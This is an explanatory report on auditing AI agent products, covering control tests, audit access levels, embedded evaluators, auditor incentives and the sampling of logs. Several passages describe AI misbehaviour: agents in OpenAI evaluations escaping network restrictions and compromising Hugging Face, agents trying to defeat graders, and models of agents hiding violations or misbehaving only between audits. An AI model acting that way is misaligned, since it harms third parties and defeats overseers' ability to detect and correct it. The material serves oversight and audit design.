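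To test the control, the auditor asks the test copy to send one email without a grant, one with an expired grant and one whose attachment differs from the approved file. The mail gateway should refuse all three. The auditor also looks for ways around the gateway, such as a webmail site that the agent can open in a browser, and finds out which administrators can turn the control off. The results are weak evidence of how the control works for customers unless the live system has the same settings, which the auditor has to check separately.

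The auditor then examines the records, starting with the gateway's deliveries, because a search that starts from the agent's log can't find an email the agent never logged. Zhao's example has only four emails with attachments, so the auditor can check them all and finds that tx-23 contradicts the claim. A firm with 40,000 such emails would have a program match them and a person examine the exceptions.

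The auditor can now rerun the events behind tx-23 in the test copy, using the same request and documents but replacing the journalist's address with one the auditor controls. One clean run is weak evidence, because a model can respond differently each time. If the agent makes the mistake in 1% of runs, there is about an 82% chance that 20 runs will all be clean. The auditor should also run ordinary tasks, since a gateway that refused every email would pass all the attack tests.

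The audit report gives the verdict, scope, exceptions and missing records. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of leading AI companies, recommends giving the audited company a structured chance to correct factual errors without letting it influence the conclusions. For example, the company could point out that the auditor misread a time stamp, but it couldn't ask for a more favorable description of tx-23.

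Finally, the firm changes the gateway so that it looks up the grant before delivering an email. The auditor repeats the failed tests and the ordinary tasks, confirms that the change is live, and checks records from a new period. The evidence still contradicts the March claim. Companies often fix problems before an audit report comes out. The report should still list those problems so that a buyer can tell whether the product passed on the first attempt or the second.

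### Pinning down what the auditor examined

Naming the model version is mostly enough to identify the subject of a model audit, but not of an agent audit, because the same model can send email freely in one product and need approval in another. Official documentation standards have been slow to reflect this difference. Zhao points out that a NIST draft covers documentation only for datasets and models and leaves whole systems to future work.

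An agent audit could include a short manifest like this one:

```
agent        document-agent 2.4
model        example-model-2026-02-10
tools        read_file, send_email (definitions: 7c1e...)
permissions  files: one folder; mail: send only
policy       P-7, version 3
approval     on; administrators cannot turn it off
```

Each line could change the result:

| Item | A change that could undo the finding |
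|---|---|
| Harness version | An update drops some replies from the log |
| Model version | The new model follows a planted instruction that the old one ignored |
| Tools | A browser gives the agent a way around the mail gateway |
| Permissions | A new token also lets the agent read the whole mailbox |
| Policy | Version 4 exempts a group of recipients |
| Deployer settings | An administrator turns off approval |

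Deployer settings are probably the hardest to cover. A product with ten on/off settings has 1,024 possible configurations, and no auditor will test them all. An auditor can reasonably test the default configuration and every setting that can weaken a control, then list the settings under which the findings hold, so that customers with different settings know the report doesn't apply to them.

Brundage and colleagues describe a related mistake, in which the auditor tests a staging copy and assumes it matches what customers use. They note that a new tool, a looser filter or different routing for some users can change the risk considerably. To check the model itself, they suggest statistical signatures, which compare the behavior of the audited and deployed versions. The auditor can compare the harness and settings more easily, by hashing them.

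### What each depth of access reveals

| Access | What the auditor can learn | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs alone | How the product responds to chosen requests and attacks | Past actions, and controls that the tests didn't trigger |
| Logs and configuration | What the agent did, and under which rules | Routes that no log covers, and how staff use their powers |
| Internal systems and staff | How the controls work in practice, who can override them and what happened after failures | Deliberate, well-organised deception |

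Auditors can test a public product's outputs without a contract with its developer. Ji and colleagues, for example, tested Claude Code's auto mode from outside Anthropic. Such tests let buyers compare products whose developers might never have agreed to an audit. The tests can't show whether a particular customer's agent was permitted to do what it did, because that depends on records an outsider doesn't have.

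Outside testers of frontier models have met similar limits. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version shortly before release is too late and too narrow. Some risks arise while a company is using a model internally, and many depend on the procedures and monitoring around the model. Models may also recognise that they are being tested. An ordinary agent company may not train any models, but its risks depend just as much on its procedures and monitoring.

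Auditors with access to internal systems can also attack a control directly. An employee of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks trying to get past OpenAI's internal system for detecting misaligned agents. METR reported in October that they had found several new vulnerabilities. A similar exercise at Anthropic in March also found new weaknesses. A customer testing either company's public products could hardly have found these problems, because the monitoring systems cover agents inside the company.

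### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make clear how much confidence an audit supports. They designed the levels for whole frontier AI companies, and they describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

| Level | Time and estimated cost | Main access | What the audit can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Several model versions through an API, and some internal documents | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in documents | Differences between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
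| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Partial access to internal systems, log samples, past incidents and staff interviews | Negligence, cherry-picked results and broken rules in the areas examined | Problems in other areas; long-running concealment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access to models, and authority to examine any system or decision | Most concealment, including major undisclosed training runs | Very sophisticated deception, such as compromised monitoring |
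| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs across the infrastructure, and inspections at short notice by several teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new ways to evade the checks |

The largest practical change comes between AAL-1 and AAL-2. At AAL-1, the auditor relies heavily on the company's own statements and typically concludes that a three-week evaluation found no evidence of a particular danger. In some other industries, this wouldn't count as an audit. At AAL-2, the auditor relies mainly on direct evidence, gathered in part by repeating some of the company's internal evaluations and checking that the audited system is the one customers use.

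In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 to be achievable by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if significant investment began soon. They recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

The levels don't fit ordinary agent products well because they combine how certain the auditor is with how much of the company they examined. The email audit would need the kind of direct evidence AAL-2 involves, but only for one claim about one product. It would probably cost far less than a million dollars. An agent company should therefore describe an audit's scope and evidence separately instead of advertising a single level.

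### METR's proposal and its work inside Anthropic

METR has been moving from testing one model at release toward examining a whole company at intervals, including the models it uses only internally. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes this approach as much more promising for risks from misaligned AI. The report draws on a pilot that METR ran in February and March with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). In October 2026, METR published a proposal for keeping the public better informed about the risk that people lose control of advanced AI.

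This kind of assessment requires far more access than a test through an API. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". According to a Japanese news report by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, the team's six members can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic also gave them company hardware and workspace, and it cannot veto the publication of their risk analysis.

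Two reviews of Anthropic's August risk report show how much the terms of an audit matter. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. The other review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), drew on the new access and extensive internal data. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed low catastrophic risks, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

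That partial disagreement is encouraging. A reviewer who had seen only the company's own account would have had much less basis for disagreeing, and a company with a veto might have been tempted to use it.

OpenAI has accepted outside assessors on somewhat narrower terms. According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), it signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Six people from Apollo will spend four months examining four claims, including that models haven't tried to subvert their developers during internal use. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how that limits the conclusions.

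In September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged the same employee-level access that Anthropic had promised. Mowshowitz welcomes the assessments but argues that the access falls short of that pledge. Former OpenAI safety researchers have also called the conditions unacceptable.

Most agent companies don't need six resident evaluators. HubSpot, for example, has no training runs to examine because OpenAI trains the model behind its agents. HubSpot's auditor could not inspect that model, and would have to combine tests of the finished product with whatever OpenAI's own assessors publish.

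Other parts of the method work well for ordinary agent companies. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September paper from an AI governance research institute, recommends that these assessments cover at least monitoring of internal agents, the agents' security controls and permissions, and model alignment. An ordinary agent company controls the first two for its own product. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes building each assessment around claims that the evaluator tries to verify or disprove. This works for a promise about emails as well as for one about scheming models. Apollo's right to disclose a refused attestation would also cost a small company nothing to include in a contract.

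### Trade secrets and customer data

Companies have good reason to worry about auditors. A developer's prompts and harness code may be valuable to a rival, and an auditor who works for several developers could leak them. Attackers also target auditors. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for public models and later probed its public systems. It believes they didn't reach any sensitive information.

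To protect a developer's confidential information, Brundage and colleagues recommend practices that companies already use for mergers. Auditors can read sensitive documents in a clean room, an isolated environment they can't copy from, or on a monitored company laptop. Different members of the audit team can be given access to different documents or sections. Another option is an automated summary of material too sensitive to share directly. The auditors' tests also have to be kept private, because a developer that can watch them can prepare its product for them. A technical setup meant to protect both sides has been tested with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, but only on small systems that weren't in production.

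A secure room lets the auditor see evidence without making it public. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic explained that this information could accelerate other AI developers. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

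This is a reasonable compromise, but readers still have to trust METR's judgment. Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently. An audit of P-7 should have less of this problem, because its decisive evidence consists of grants, recipients and hashes. The auditor can report how many emails failed without revealing any client's name or any of the developer's code.

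Customer data needs separate handling because the developer usually has no right to share it. The auditor can test controls with an account filled with invented documents. To check real records, the auditor can supply a script that runs inside the customer's systems, compares the logs and returns only the totals and the identifiers of exceptions. The auditor then asks to see those exceptions in full. The customer could tamper with the script or its inputs, so the auditor should check the script's hash and compare some of the results with the original records.

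### Auditing a product that changes every week

An agent company might release a new version before the auditor has finished the report on the old one. If every release required a complete audit, the company would have to stop either releasing new versions or having them audited.

Brundage and colleagues suggest that each finding state the conditions under which it holds, and that it lapse automatically when one of them changes. The manifest makes this practical for an agent. A program can compare the live manifest with the audited one after every release and identify which findings need another look:

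- A new model version triggers the behavioral scenarios again, both the attacks and the ordinary tasks.
- A new tool or broader permission triggers the search for routes around the gateway.
- A change to the approval code or the gateway triggers the control tests.
- A new policy version starts a new claim.

Cosmetic changes, such as a new button colour, don't trigger repeat tests. The company could run most of the repeat tests automatically and give the auditor the results, with the auditor choosing some tests that the company doesn't know in advance. Customers should be able to see which findings are current, ideally on a public page that gives the date and version for each one.

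The list depends on someone correctly judging which changes matter. An update to an approval screen might look cosmetic but move the recipient's address to where users have to scroll to find it, so they no longer see whom they are emailing. The auditor, not the product team, should therefore write the rules for what counts as a minor change. A finding should also expire after a fixed time, because an outside service can change without any entry in the manifest.

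### When the law requires an outside assessment

When providers of agent products get an outside assessment, it is usually to meet a contract or win a sale rather than to comply with the law. The EU AI Act requires a conformity assessment for high-risk systems, but providers carry it out themselves for most of the uses in Annex III, including recruitment and credit. Some biometric systems must be assessed by an outside organization called a notified body. AI in regulated products follows the assessment procedure for the product, which may also involve a notified body. These duties start on the same dates as the logging duties for high-risk systems.

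The Act also requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including through adversarial testing, but it doesn't require an outsider to do this. Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's 2025 code of practice commit to using independent external evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company can't find a qualified evaluator. The European Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so.

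California's frontier AI law, SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but not to commission an audit. Several developers have since gone further by signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Anthropic, companies pledged in the accord to work with independent external auditors or evaluators.

An agent company is more likely to face an audit requirement under a law about a particular use. Since 2023, New York City has barred employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results. An agent that scores job applicants could fall under this rule. The required audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. It doesn't check whether the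 agent stayed within its permissions or whether anyone approved the rejection emails it sent.

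## Who pays the auditor and how often audits happen

In the April engagement, the firm with the document agent picks the auditor, pays the fee and decides whether to hire the same auditor next year. If the auditor reports tx-23, the firm has to explain the finding to its customers and has a reason to hire a more lenient auditor. Even without a bribe, an auditor who wants to be rehired might accept a doubtful explanation or skip some of the work, and the customers who rely on the report would probably never find out.

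### The pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence on the effects of changing this arrangement comes from Indian factories. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment run with the pollution regulator in the state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state had required highly polluting plants to have an outside auditor measure their emissions three times a year. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor.

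Under the existing safeguards, an auditor who filed a false report could lose their certification, and no audit firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row. But plants could still shop for a lenient auditor. They paid INR 24,000 on average (about $480 at the study's exchange rate), while a proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly INR 40,000. At that price, some auditors presumably did not take all the readings they reported.

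The researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a new system with four parts:

- The researchers chose each plant's auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat INR 45,000.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the percentage, but the visits were unannounced.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The least accurate quarter of auditors got INR 35,000 per audit and the most accurate half got INR 52,500.

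Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, often just within it. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to do this. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from recruiting more honest firms. The plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties.

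The experiment tested the four parts only as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. Auditors could take the higher fee and still report in the plant's favour if there were no repeat checks, and they could still win business by being known as lenient if they weren't assigned at random.

### What carries over to software audits

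When an agent company chooses its auditor, the auditor has the same incentive as a factory's auditor to report favorable results. Repeat checks may be easier for software, because a second auditor can examine the same log entries months later, whereas a factory's emissions may change between visits. Behavioral tests are harder to repeat, because the company may have updated the model in the meantime.

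Gujarat also had a regulator that could close a plant or disconnect its electricity, and the plants probably reduced their pollution because they expected accurate reports to lead to penalties. An agent company usually commissions an audit voluntarily, so it can refuse an auditor it didn't choose or go without an audit. It also has less reason to fix problems if its customers never read the audit report.

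Pollution limits are also numerical, so a false reading is fairly easy to prove. A claim like P-7 has this advantage, but if a claim is vague, a repeat check won't show which auditor was lenient.

### The allegations against Delve

A dispute over Delve, a startup that sells software for obtaining security certificates, concerns whether auditors in the technology industry are independent. IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) reports that an anonymous whistleblower accused Delve of fabricating evidence for SOC 2 reports and for ISO 27001, an information security standard. The whistleblower also accused it of sending customers to audit firms that approved reports without proper checks. Some customers, including Lovable, which sells an AI tool for building software, announced that they were leaving Delve, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*.

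Delve denies the allegations. It says independent auditors, not Delve, issue the reports, and that the allegedly fabricated evidence consisted of standard templates. In *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, its chief executive, Kaushik, describes the posts as a smear campaign by someone who stole company data. Kaushik also admits that Delve fell short of its own standards as it grew. The company said it was removing some firms from its network of auditors, halting automation that interacted with audits and offering customers free re-audits. Delve and Y Combinator, the startup accelerator that backed it, have since parted ways, according to Observatorio Global UDLAP's *Embattled startup Delve has ‘parted ways’ with Y Combinator*.

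The allegations may be wrong, but Delve confirmed in its reply that it maintained a network of auditors for its customers. An audit firm that gets much of its work through such a platform has a reason to please the platform as well as the customer. A buyer who receives a SOC 2 report should therefore ask who selected the auditor and whether the auditor collected the evidence directly. IANS Research warns that the companies that relied on the certificates may bear the legal consequences if the certificates are flawed.

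### How many actions to check

Even an honest auditor can miss violations by checking too few actions. Suppose a share r of an agent's actions break the policy and the auditor examines n of them at random. Each action has a probability of 1 − r of being fine, so the chance of finding at least one violation is

P = 1 − (1 − r)^n

| Share of actions that break the policy | 100 checked | 299 checked | 3,000 checked |
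|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 26% | 95% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 3% | 26% |

A sample of a few hundred can therefore give good evidence that violations are uncommon, but almost no evidence that there are none. If a firm sent 40,000 emails with attachments and only one broke the policy, a random sample of 299 would have less than a 1% chance of including that email. Sampling is therefore mainly useful where a person has to read the content. For P-7, a program can check every email.

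The formula also relies on three assumptions. The auditor must choose the actions at random, preferably after receiving a checkpoint of the log, so that the firm can't alter the selected entries. The log must be complete, and the auditor must recognise any violation in the sample. If the auditor recognises only half of violations, the chance of finding one at r = 1% with 299 samples falls from 95% to 78%, and getting back to 95% takes about 600 samples.

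*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies similar arithmetic to a company's controls. If an auditor inspects 8 of 20 controls and notices a fault in an inspected control 80% of the time, the chance of catching a particular fault is 0.8 × 8/20 = 32%. Over three yearly audits, the chance rises to 1 − 0.68³, or about 69%, if the audits are independent.

The paper recommends improving detection or targeting rather than adding auditors. But in its example, perfect detection would raise the yearly chance of catching a problem only to 40%, while inspecting all 20 controls at the existing detection rate would raise it to 80%. Automated checks are probably most valuable because they make it cheap to inspect every control.

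AI can also read the logs, but this can be expensive. In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations escaped their network restrictions and compromised parts of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's investigators used AI to analyse about 1,300 transcripts, some millions of tokens long. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that they spent roughly $400,000 on model use and were still unsure whether the AI readers were right.

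An outside auditor who reads logs with the same family of models as the audited agent may also miss the same faults as the agent. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) models this case. Under its assumed parameters, in three of four fault categories, such an auditor finds and reports only 8.9% of the faults the company missed. The figure is 90% for the fourth category, altered records, because tamper-evident logs expose alterations whichever model reads them. Neither figure is a measurement, but using another vendor's model is an inexpensive precaution.

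### When the company knows the schedule

Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *A Benchmark for Strategic Auditee Gaming Under Continuous Compliance Monitoring*, simulated how a company could exploit the timing of audits. In each of 12 rounds, the company reports a score between 0 and 1, such as a measure of how evenly it treats different groups. The auditor learns the true score only in the rounds it audits. The researchers tried several ways of misreporting against a one-off audit, an audit every third round and audits in four random rounds:

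| What the company does | One-off | Every third round | Four random rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift: adds 5 percentage points to every score | Found after 5 rounds | 2 rounds | 1.3 rounds |
| Selection: reports the best of five estimates | Not reported | 2.7 rounds | 2.3 rounds |
| Delay: reports the score from two rounds earlier | Not reported | 6.4 rounds | Not reported |
| Smaller sample: cuts it from 1,000 to 100 and adds 5 points | Never found | Never found | Never found |
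| Timing: adds 5 points only in unaudited rounds | Never found | Never found | Never found |

The results for delay are hard to interpret because the true score rose and fell at random, so an old score was as likely to hurt the company as to help it. If a product were steadily getting worse, delay would consistently make it look better than it was.

The smaller sample hides exaggeration because an auditor has to allow for chance. For a score of 50%, the margin is 3.1 percentage points with 1,000 cases and 9.8 with 100, so the auditor can detect a 5-point exaggeration in the larger sample but not in the smaller one. More frequent audits don't help. When the researchers added a rule that flagged any sample below 500, the auditor caught the company at the first audit, but such a rule would also flag honest companies with few cases.

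Another policy was to audit every round once a result looked suspicious. Against simple drift, this halved the harm that accumulated in unaudited rounds compared with auditing every third round. It never caught the company that misreported only between audits, because every audit looked clean.

That company could escape even the random audits because it knew the dates in advance. Burnat and Davidson expect that keeping the dates secret would remove this advantage, but they didn't test it. An auditor who secretly picks four months out of twelve has only about a 3% chance of missing a company that breaks its policy in six months of the year, but a two-in-three chance of missing one that breaks it in a single month.

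If the logs keep a full record of grants and deliveries, the auditor can wait until the year has ended to choose which months to examine, or can examine all twelve. The company then can't behave well only in the audited months, because it doesn't know which they will be. Live tests of a control can't be done afterwards in this way, because they show how the control behaves on the day of the test.

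### When more audits lead to better hiding

Choosing which months to audit afterwards is useful only if nobody has altered the records in the meantime. Gans and Holden (2026), in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, study this problem with an economic model in which a developer oversees an AI agent that can break a rule and spend effort hiding it. More auditing deters some violations, but an agent that still breaks the rule has more reason to hide it. The share of remaining violations that the developer catches can therefore fall as audits become more frequent, and a drop in detected violations may be a sign of more concealment.

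A simplified version with invented numbers shows why the records matter so much. Let g be the agent's gain from a violation, a the chance of an audit, q the chance that the evidence survives and S the penalty. Breaking the rule doesn't pay if

a × q × S > g

With g = 10, q = 0.5 and a penalty of S = 100, the developer has to audit more than 20% of the time. If the penalty is 1,000, just over 2% is enough. But if the agent can erase all the evidence at a cost of 4, it still gains 6, no matter how often the developer audits or how large the penalty is.

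Rare audits can also fail if the agent can find out when they will happen. Suppose finding out reduces its payoff by 3, and it then breaks the rule only when no audit is coming. Its average gain is (1 − a) × 10 − 3, where a is the probability of an audit and 10 is the gain from breaking the rule. This is positive when the developer audits less than 70% of the time, however large the penalty is.

Gans and Holden conclude that rare audits can deter every type of agent if the evidence survives concealment, the agent can't learn in advance whether it will be audited, and the developer can make the penalty as large as necessary. They apply these conditions to the Hugging Face incident. Many of the agents expected a check on how they had obtained their answers and tried to defeat it, although OpenAI's grader didn't include one. The evidence of the main violation survived, but the anticipated penalty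 was too small because an agent could lose at most its credit for the task. The grader was also fixed in advance, which gave agents a reason to investigate it.

This argument is theoretical and depends on strong assumptions. The agent must understand the odds and act on them, and a penalty in its training must change its preferences. Gans and Holden acknowledge that a nominal penalty may not do this. Their central case also involves a developer and its own agent, whereas an outside auditor deals with a company. A company can go bankrupt or stop buying audits, so enormous penalties are less realistic and surviving records matter even more.

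Jin, Sokol and Wagman (2026) reach a related result in *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring*, which models a regulator and a company that can redesign a harmful practice each time it is caught. A modest increase in monitoring can create more enforcement work without reducing total harm, because the company keeps redesigning the practice. The company stops only when the investment in monitoring is large enough. If people have to review everything an AI monitor flags, false alarms matter as much as the detection rate.

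### Which remedies are affordable

| Remedy | Extra cost | Who could introduce it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published scope and findings | Very low | The company, in its contract with the auditor | A lenient auditor can publish a lenient report |
| Random re-checks | About a fifth of the fee for a 20% re-check | The company or a large customer | The second auditor needs the same access |
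| Pooled fees | Administration, and a fee that covers the real work | An industry group, insurer or regulator | Companies can leave a voluntary pool |
| Assigned auditors | Finding and matching qualified auditors | A regulator or large customer | There may be too few specialists |
| Auditor liability | Higher fees and insurance | Contracts, courts or legislation | Someone has to discover the false report |

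A company can start by publishing the scope and findings of its audits. The contract should also let the auditor disclose that an engagement ended early. Otherwise, the company could dismiss an auditor who found tx-23 and publish only the next auditor's report. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard terms that prevent companies from shopping for favorable auditors, disclosure of financial ties, and waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and audit firms.

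Random re-checks are probably the next best value. They cost little for a claim like P-7 because the second auditor can reuse the same sealed records. The company shouldn't choose the second auditor either, or it could hire two lenient ones.

Pooled fees and assigned auditors address the conflict more directly but need someone with enough power to impose them. A bank that buys agents from several vendors could choose the auditor and build the fee into each contract, but a small customer couldn't insist on this. The bank would want accurate findings because it would bear some of the losses from a bad agent.

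Liability is a weak deterrent if nobody repeats the auditor's work. Gujarat's auditors already risked losing their certification for false reports, but false reports were still common. For the most advanced AI companies, Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit body that would set standards for auditors and could revoke their accreditation, similar to the one that oversees the accountants of US public companies. It would need the power to repeat some audits, and governments would have to approve its standards, so this remedy would take longer than adding a clause to next year's audit contract.

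## How commercial incentives help and hinder these measures

Few laws require limits, approvals, logs or audits for an ordinary agent product, so companies largely decide for themselves what to build and what to publish.

The 2025 AI Agent Index, published in February 2026, is the best source on what developers choose to disclose. Staufer and colleagues looked up 45 facts about each of 30 prominent agent products, using only public information. Eight of the 45 concerned safety, evaluation and social impact, and the researchers found nothing for 135 of the resulting 240 entries.

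| What the researchers looked for | Number of products |
|---|---|
| A system card (a report on a system's risks and tests) for the agent itself, not just its model | 4 |
| Published results on capability benchmarks | 9 |
| No internal safety results disclosed | 25 |
| No information about third-party testing | 23 |
| No documented compliance standard, such as SOC 2 | 5 |

Claude Code was the only product with information in all eight safety fields, while the products from Moonshot AI and Manus each had information in one. Information was missing from 66% of safety entries for products for businesses and 44% for chat products.

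An empty entry doesn't prove that a company skips the practice. The researchers wrote "None found" when they found no public information, and "None" only when they could confirm that something was absent. A company may test its agent thoroughly and show the results only to customers who sign a confidentiality agreement. Developers had four weeks to correct their entries, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments.

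The figures are also a year old. In June 2026, the AI Agent Index website still presented the 2025 edition, although some of the products had changed a lot since it came out. But more products came with capability results than with safety results, and that difference is still informative because a company that publishes one kind could presumably publish the other.

### Who pays and who benefits

Part of the explanation is that the developer pays for most of these measures while other people get much of the benefit:

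| Measure | What it costs the developer | Who else benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Scope limits | Set-up work, and some legitimate tasks that fail | Deployers, and people whose data the agent can reach |
| Approval prompts | A slower product | Deployers, and people who receive the agent's messages |
| Audit logs | Storage, and evidence that others can use against the developer | Deployers, and anyone the agent harms |
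| Disclosure | Some lost sales, and websites that block the agent | People and websites that deal with the agent |
| Third-party audit | Fees, staff time and published weaknesses | Buyers and insurers |

An agent can harm people who have no contract with its developer. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face had little leverage because it had no such contract. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026), a paper for the think tank CSIS, reports that Hugging Face asked OpenAI for a full log of the agents' actions and $100 million in computing power for community defences. OpenAI had agreed to neither by early September. The log would help Hugging Face understand the attack, but it could also support a legal claim against OpenAI.

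Customers suffer some of the harm too, but they can't easily judge quality before they buy. Two vendors may both advertise a "full audit log" when one records the recipient of every email and the other records only that an email tool ran. If customers can't tell the difference, they won't pay extra for the better log, even though it costs more to build. The economist George Akerlof described this problem in 1970 for used cars, where sellers of good cars leave the market because buyers will pay only the price of an average one.

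### When a measure pays for itself

A developer that cares only about profit adopts a measure when

C < L + R

where C is the yearly cost of the measure, L is the expected loss that the developer itself avoids, and R is the profit on the extra revenue the measure brings in.

The following numbers are invented. Suppose a developer could spend €300,000 a year on a mail gateway that refuses any email without a grant and keeps its own log. The gateway would reduce the yearly chance of a serious leak from 10% to 4%. A leak would cost the developer €1 million, its customers €6 million and outsiders €3 million.

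The developer avoids an expected loss of 0.06 × €1 million = €60,000, and a few careful customers bring in another €100,000 of profit. The total is €160,000, so the developer doesn't add the gateway, even though it would prevent €600,000 of expected harm each year. Outside pressure can change that:

| Situation | L | R | L + R | Worth €300,000? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No outside pressure | €60,000 | €100,000 | €160,000 | No |
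| A regulator imposes a €5 million fine after half of all leaks | €210,000 | €100,000 | €310,000 | Yes, just |
| A customer worth €200,000 in yearly profit buys only products with such a gateway | €60,000 | €300,000 | €360,000 | Yes |
| Insurers give the developer's customers €180,000 in discounts, and the developer raises its prices to match | €60,000 | €280,000 | €340,000 | Yes |

The discount has to go to the customers, because they would save €360,000 in expected losses and their insurers could afford to give half of that back. The developer's own insurer would save only €60,000 in claims and couldn't offer a discount much larger than that. If the developer's premium didn't depend on the gateway at all, insurance would weaken the developer's incentive to prevent leaks, because the developer would no longer lose anything in one.

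The fine could also discourage the developer from installing the gateway, because the gateway's log could help the regulator prove that a leak took place. If the log raised the chance of a fine after a leak from 50% to 90%, the gateway would reduce the expected yearly fine only from €250,000 to €180,000. L + R would then be €230,000, and the developer would again do without the gateway. A regulator that fines companies for leaks should therefore also fine them for missing records.

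Real developers don't know these probabilities, and many of their staff care about safety for its own sake. The rule is still useful because it shows which number a proposed policy would change, and by how much.

### What business customers ask for

This account may be too pessimistic about business customers. A hospital that gives an agent access to patient records wants to control the agent's permissions, export its logs and show its own auditors a certificate. A vendor whose product doesn't allow this may lose the sale. OpenAI presents the option to require approvals as a selling point of its workspace agents, which suggests that customers see approvals as more than a nuisance.

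The best indirect evidence of this demand is that only five products in the Index lacked a compliance standard. By contrast, 25 disclosed no internal safety results. HubSpot's Breeze is typical. The company lists certifications such as SOC 2 and mentions a penetration test, in which specialists try to break into a system, but publishes neither the method nor the results. Companies seem to supply the documents that purchasing departments know how to request, but the Index didn't record what customers asked for, so this isn't proof.

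Purchasing departments could therefore achieve a lot with little effort by asking better questions. They could ask which system records external emails, whether the customer can export that record, which approvals an administrator can turn off, and how often prompt injections succeeded against the current version with the customer's own tools. The answers would help the customer much more than another certificate would.

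Some measures also improve the product. Auto mode stopped far more dangerous commands than Anthropic's testers did, and Anthropic reports that teams using it produce more. In the tests by Zhu and colleagues, restricting file paths greatly reduced attacks without reducing the work completed. A developer needs no outside pressure to adopt measures like these. But removing approval prompts is profitable because it saves time, so a developer would also profit from an automated reviewer that was fast but inaccurate, at least until something went wrong.

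Companies now also sell governance as a product. According to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026), the San Francisco startup Harbor has raised $10 million to monitor a company's agents, block bad calls and insure the remaining risk. A seller that pays for the failures it misses has a better reason to catch them than one that sells only monitoring. Harbor also benefits if customers think the risk is large, as does AIUC, the insurer behind the AIUC-1 certificate. AIUC estimates that an AI catastrophe could cause around $100 billion in direct damage, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks*.

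### Insurers mostly exclude AI

In principle, insurers could solve the problem that customers can't judge quality. An insurer can inspect many products, compare their claims records and charge more for the bad ones. Allen points out that building owners follow fire codes mainly because they can't get fire insurance otherwise.

So far, most insurers have responded to AI by excluding it from their policies. Allen reports that more than 60 US property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and that state regulators have approved over 80% of these requests. In July, the organisation that writes standard policy wording for US insurers confirmed it was drafting exclusions for AI agents. An exclusion gives a company no reason to keep better logs, because the policy won't cover AI losses either way.

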